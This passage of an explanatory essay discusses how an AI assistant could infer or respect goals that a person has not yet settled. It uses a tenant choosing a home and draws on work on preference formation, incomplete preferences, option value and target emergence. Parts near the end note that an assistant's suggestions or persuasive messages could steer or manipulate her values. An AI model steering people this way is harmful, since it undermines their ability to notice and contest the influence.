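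The television comparison also lets Wentworth and Lorell distinguish learning about values from a change in values. If viewers notice a patch on the object that was also visible in earlier pictures, they have learned something about it. If later pictures consistently show a different shape, the object has changed. Wentworth and Lorell say that values can change in this way when people grow older or have children. If half of the screen turns blue, the television has probably broken, and they treat the rush from a drug as a similar fault.

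This suits hidden goals well, and it would let an assistant treat the tenant's unease in the country as evidence without taking it at face value. But if the tenant would grow to love any home she lived in for a year, the most compact description of her feelings may be that she values whatever is familiar. Even if that is a real and stable fact about her, and captures everything her rewards have in common, it would not tell the assistant where she should live now.

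Rewards also depend on what people do, and people may take their past actions as a guide to what they want. *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (tsvibt, 2022), a LessWrong essay, suggests that many values arise this way. A person looks back at behaviour that had no single purpose and asks what someone acting that way would have been trying to do. She then adopts the answer as a goal and pursues it more deliberately than before. In effect, she performs inverse reinforcement learning on herself and then trains herself on the result.

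As one piece of evidence, tsvibt cites experiments on small requests. People who have agreed to display a small sign are much more likely to agree later to a big, ugly one with a similar message, perhaps because they have concluded that the cause matters to them. tsvibt acknowledges that such evidence is weak. For example, people who have done one good thing sometimes feel free to do the opposite next time. Infants take a special interest in snakes, and the hypothesis can explain why some later fear them, but they could equally have concluded that snakes were good to eat. tsvibt doesn't say how people choose among the goals that would fit their past, and admits that it isn't obvious how to test the idea against its rivals.

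A rival explanation is that people only pretend to hold a value to impress others. If so, they should mostly drop it in private, whereas people who have adopted it should keep to it. In one experiment, people argued for political answers they had never given, and still leaned towards them a week later. This also fits the idea that people adopt goals they have attributed to themselves. But the experimenters had planted those opinions, so the result does not show how often people form values this way in ordinary life.

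If tsvibt is even partly right, an assistant should be careful about telling people what it has inferred. Suppose the tenant has looked at four flats near parks, mostly because those were the ones on offer. The assistant says, "You seem to care about being near nature." She finds this plausible and flattering, and begins to insist on a park. Her later choices will confirm the assistant's estimate, even though it was wrong when made. Under Wentworth and Lorell's theory, this could count as a change in her values, but only an observer with good records from before the remark could detect it.

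### Standards for a role

An assistant could avoid much of this by not aiming at her values at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise reward learning for assuming that preferences are static and complete. They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, and that the people a system affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

A good human letting agent works roughly like this. He tells his client about the damp and who is paying his commission, shows her more than one sort of home, and doesn't rush her into signing. He can do this well without knowing how she would rank every flat in the city, or whether she has a ranking. The proposal therefore works better for unsettled goals than any method that needs to estimate a complete reward function.

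People may disagree about the role as much as they disagree about homes. Some clients want an agent who questions their request, and others want one who finds what they asked for without comment. Letting agents have laws and a long history of complaints to guide them, but a general-purpose AI assistant has neither a settled role nor a single kind of client. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that people often agree on a fair procedure when they can't agree on a result, as they do with courts and elections. That seems right, but it moves much of the difficulty into the negotiation.

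Later papers try to specify what such standards should protect. *Full-Stack Alignment* calls for structured descriptions of values that would help a system tell a person's lasting values from her passing preferences. This would help if the tenant were tempted by a fashionable kitchen. It would help less with daytime noise, because she doesn't have a view about it yet. Kanwal and Tran's comparison with a human tutor also relies on a role, but tutors change their students in very different ways.

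Standards for a role also leave some choices open. They might require the assistant to tell the tenant that the order of viewings can influence her, or to choose the order at random, but they don't specify which home is right for her. This seems an advantage when her goal is indeterminate, as long as she is there to choose. If she is away and the assistant has to sign a lease for her by midnight, it needs another basis for choosing.

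### Keeping the gap in the model

In that situation, the assistant could at least keep track of what she has not settled. In 1962 Robert Aumann dropped the assumption that people can rank everything. He showed that if a person's preferences meet the other usual conditions of expected utility theory, we can still number her options so that whichever she prefers gets the higher number. But one home may also get a higher number than another when she has not ranked the two, so a single list of numbers hides the gaps in her ranking.

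A set of utility functions can represent a person's preferences even when she leaves some options unranked. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok gave conditions under which a person finds one option at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set scores it at least as high. If some functions score the first option higher and others score the second higher, she leaves the two unranked. For the tenant, each function can represent one acceptable way of making "somewhere quiet" precise.

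| Home | If quiet means quiet at night | If quiet means quiet all day |
|---|---|---|
| Her present lodgings | 5 | 5 |
| The silent country house | 4 | 9 |
| The flat on the busy street | 9 | 4 |
| The room above the nightclub | 1 | 0 |

Both readings rank the nightclub last, so the assistant can rule it out before she decides anything. They rank the house and the flat in opposite orders, and a model that averaged the two readings would score both options at 6.5 and wrongly treat a gap in her preferences as indifference. Averaging also assumes that a point on one reading is worth the same as a point on the other, and nothing in her preferences supports that.

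Such gaps may be common. Walasek and Brown (2023) suggest in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* that people have no universal scale of value and that values without a common measure pervade everyday choices. They conclude that most models of decision-making in economics and psychology are fundamentally limited. If they are right, designers can't treat the tenant as a rare exception and give everybody else a single reward function.

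A cautious assistant might act only when acting scores higher than doing nothing under every function in the set. With the numbers in the table, it would leave her in her lodgings permanently, because the house is worse than the lodgings if she needs quiet only at night, and the flat is worse if she needs it all day. Yet in either case, one of the two homes would be a great improvement. Under the rule proposed by Carroll and colleagues, any set of preferences a person could come to have can similarly block an action, so that rule often leads to inaction too.

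The assistant gives up less value if it applies the rule to plans instead of homes. On either reading, tossing a coin between the house and the flat has an expected value of 6.5, which is higher than the value of the lodgings. Letting her try each home and then decide is better still. If the trials lower the value by one point, she can expect 8 on either reading, provided that they lead her to settle on one. So a rule that forbids the assistant to choose for her can still require it to help her choose.

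Choosing arbitrarily whenever the readings disagree can leave the tenant worse off on every reading. Suppose she lives in the country house, which scores 4 and 9. The assistant moves her to the flat, and later back to the same house at a higher rent, which lowers its scores to 3 and 8. The readings disagree about each move, so the assistant's rule allows both. The assistant can prevent this by remembering which homes she has given up and never moving her to a home that every reading ranks below one of them.

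Much depends on who decides which functions belong in the set. If the designers include only a few, they settle part of her goal without asking her. Almost any plan will score badly on at least one function if they include every strange reading imaginable. Richardson's conditions on specification help a little by excluding readings that her request clearly rules out, but they do not draw a sharp boundary.

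### What it is worth to keep both homes open

If the assistant can put off the choice, it needs to know how much delay is worth. The economist David Kreps published the standard account of this in 1979. He considered someone who chooses a set of options now, called a menu, and chooses from the menu later when she may have different tastes. The value of a menu M is

V(M) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s)

where s is a possible future taste, p(s) is its probability, u(x, s) is how good option x would be for someone with that taste, and the maximum is over the options in M.

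Suppose the tenant is equally likely to develop either of two tastes. One would make home A worth 10 to her and home B worth nothing, and the other would reverse those values. If she commits to either home now, her expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If she keeps both open, she will get 10 whichever taste she develops, so she should be willing to give up as much as 5 to delay the decision. If holding both homes costs 2 in deposits, waiting is worth 10 − 2 = 8.

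Kreps also proved that, conversely, if a person never prefers a smaller menu to a larger one that includes it, and meets one further consistency condition, she chooses among menus as if she were adding up the value of her best option under each possible future taste. But her choices do not reveal how probable each taste is. She would value the menus the same way if the first taste had a probability of one quarter and made A worth 20, while the second had a probability of three quarters and made B worth about 6.7. An assistant that sees her pay to keep both homes open can infer that she is unsure which she will want, but not which taste is more likely.

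When a tenant's goal is hidden, the assistant can try to estimate the probability that she prefers a particular home in other ways, for instance from what similar tenants turned out to want, but when her goal is indeterminate, there may be no such probability until somebody arranges the viewings. If, as before, she has a 0.8 chance of preferring whichever home she sees first, the assistant sets each home's probability by choosing the order, so it can't treat that probability as a neutral fact about her.

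Part of Kreps's conclusion holds without probabilities. If waiting is free, keeping both homes open is at least as good as committing to A with either taste, and better with one of them. If waiting requires a deposit, however small, the better choice depends on her taste. With a deposit of 2, waiting is worth 8 with either taste, while committing to A is worth 10 with the first and nothing with the second. An assistant that recommends an option only when it is at least as good with both tastes therefore can't recommend either. A designer could tell it to avoid the worst possible result, which favours waiting, but that is a judgement about how cautious to be on her behalf and does not come from her goal.

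Waiting can also prevent a goal from forming. The calculation assumes that the tenant's tastes will develop the same way whether or not she commits. Yet she may come to love a home partly by painting the walls, getting to know the neighbours and giving up the thought of leaving. If she keeps her boxes packed in case she prefers the other place, neither home may ever be worth 10 to her. The same is true of marriages and careers, and an assistant that always favoured keeping options open would advise people poorly about them.

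### Whether the person has to take part

All of these proposals give the assistant something to do while the tenant makes up her mind. Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Boundaries of Automation* that for some tasks an AI can't skip that stage, however capable it becomes.

Fourati and colleagues argue that in some tasks the standard for success becomes definite only through interaction, so there is no standard at all unless a person takes part. They call this target emergence, and they distinguish it from two more familiar reasons for keeping people involved. People may be better than AI at part of a task, such as tasting a new food, but AI may catch up. People may also value taking part, as when a student wants to understand a proof and not just have one.

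A target can emerge in three ways, which closely match discovery, specification and construction. Interaction may reveal a target the person already had, as when a researcher knows what her paper contributes but needs several drafts to express it. It may refine a broad target, as when "persuasive" comes to mean clear, rigorous and accessible. Or it may create a new target, as when a designer who wanted a minimalist product sees some alternatives and decides that accessibility matters more. The first case weakens the general claim, because the target exists before the interaction, and an AI that could infer it some other way would not need the person's help.

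Fourati and colleagues accept this about targets that interaction only reveals. They also expect people to automate the routine work once a target is stable. Their argument is strongest for targets that interaction refines or constitutes. The main objection is that a good enough AI could simulate the interaction, predict what the person would end up wanting, and provide it at once.

They reply partly with a calculation. In their example, a target can take only two values and switches between them with probability 0.05 in each round, for reasons that nobody can observe beforehand. The AI has at most a 0.95 chance of predicting each round correctly, so its chance of predicting 100 rounds in a row is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. They acknowledge that the AI could still know how likely each possible sequence of values was.

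But an assistant doesn't need to predict every step. Suppose the tenant will view 100 homes and the assistant can predict each of her reactions with 95 per cent accuracy. It will almost certainly get some wrong, but it can still predict which flat she ends up in if she would end up there whatever happened along the way. In the two-value example, the final target is as hard to predict as a coin toss only because it never settles, whereas the objection is about people who eventually do.

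Fourati and colleagues have a better reply for those people. Someone asks an AI system for a picture of a modern coffee shop. The system correctly predicts that after many drafts she would prefer a warm neighbourhood café, and it produces that picture immediately. She rejects it because she hasn't yet made the comparisons that would have led her to want it.

The system might add an explanation so persuasive that she accepts the café at once. Fourati and colleagues answer that the explanation then does what the longer interaction would have done, so she has still participated, in compressed form. This saves their claim but makes it much weaker. If reading one irresistible message counts as participation, the need for participation hardly limits automation and gives her little protection, since a manipulative message would satisfy it too. They do treat manipulation as a separate wrong, which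 they define as steering people while undermining their ability to notice, examine, contest or redirect the influence.

### Which interaction to simulate

The simulation objection has a weakness however well the AI predicts. Suppose the assistant has a perfect model of the tenant who tends to prefer whichever home she sees first. The model correctly predicts that she will probably want A if she sees A first and B if she sees B first. Greater accuracy would not help the assistant decide which of the two interactions it should treat as hers.

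If the assistant runs many simulations and goes with the majority, the result still depends on how often it chooses to show A first. If it shows A first in 600 of 1,000 simulations, she will end up wanting A in about 600 × 0.8 + 400 × 0.2 = 560. If it shows A first in only 400, she will want A in about 440.

If the assistant simulated the search she would have made alone, the choice would depend on which advertisement reached her first. Nor can the assistant use her later approval to choose between two interactions if she would approve of both. It might look for the process that an ideally informed version of her would choose, but that again raises Carlsmith's question of how to idealise her.

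The simulation objection works for hidden goals, where every fair interaction leads to the same answer and the assistant can try to reach it sooner. It fails for indeterminate goals when fair interactions lead to different answers. Someone then has to settle what the tenant's goal will be, and she has a reason to take part because it is her life, however well anyone can predict her.

Even then, "necessary" is too strong. People often hand over decisions they have not made, as when they tell a waiter to bring whatever is good. The tenant could tell the assistant to choose between A and B, and be happy with the result. The assistant would be doing what she asked, as long as it did not claim to have discovered that she wanted A all along. To delegate in this way, she needs to know that her goal is open and that the assistant will settle it, and be able to take the decision back.

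The choice of interaction also has effects beyond any one person. Fourati and colleagues call it "target collapse" when a system narrows people's options too early and leads many of them towards similar goals. If a popular assistant simulated every such tenant's search with A first, about 80 per cent of these tenants would end up wanting homes like A, and each forecast would look accurate. Fourati and colleagues recommend that systems let people compare alternatives, return to earlier versions and keep other directions open. Under this approach, the tenant would see the forecast for each order of viewings before the assistant acted on either.
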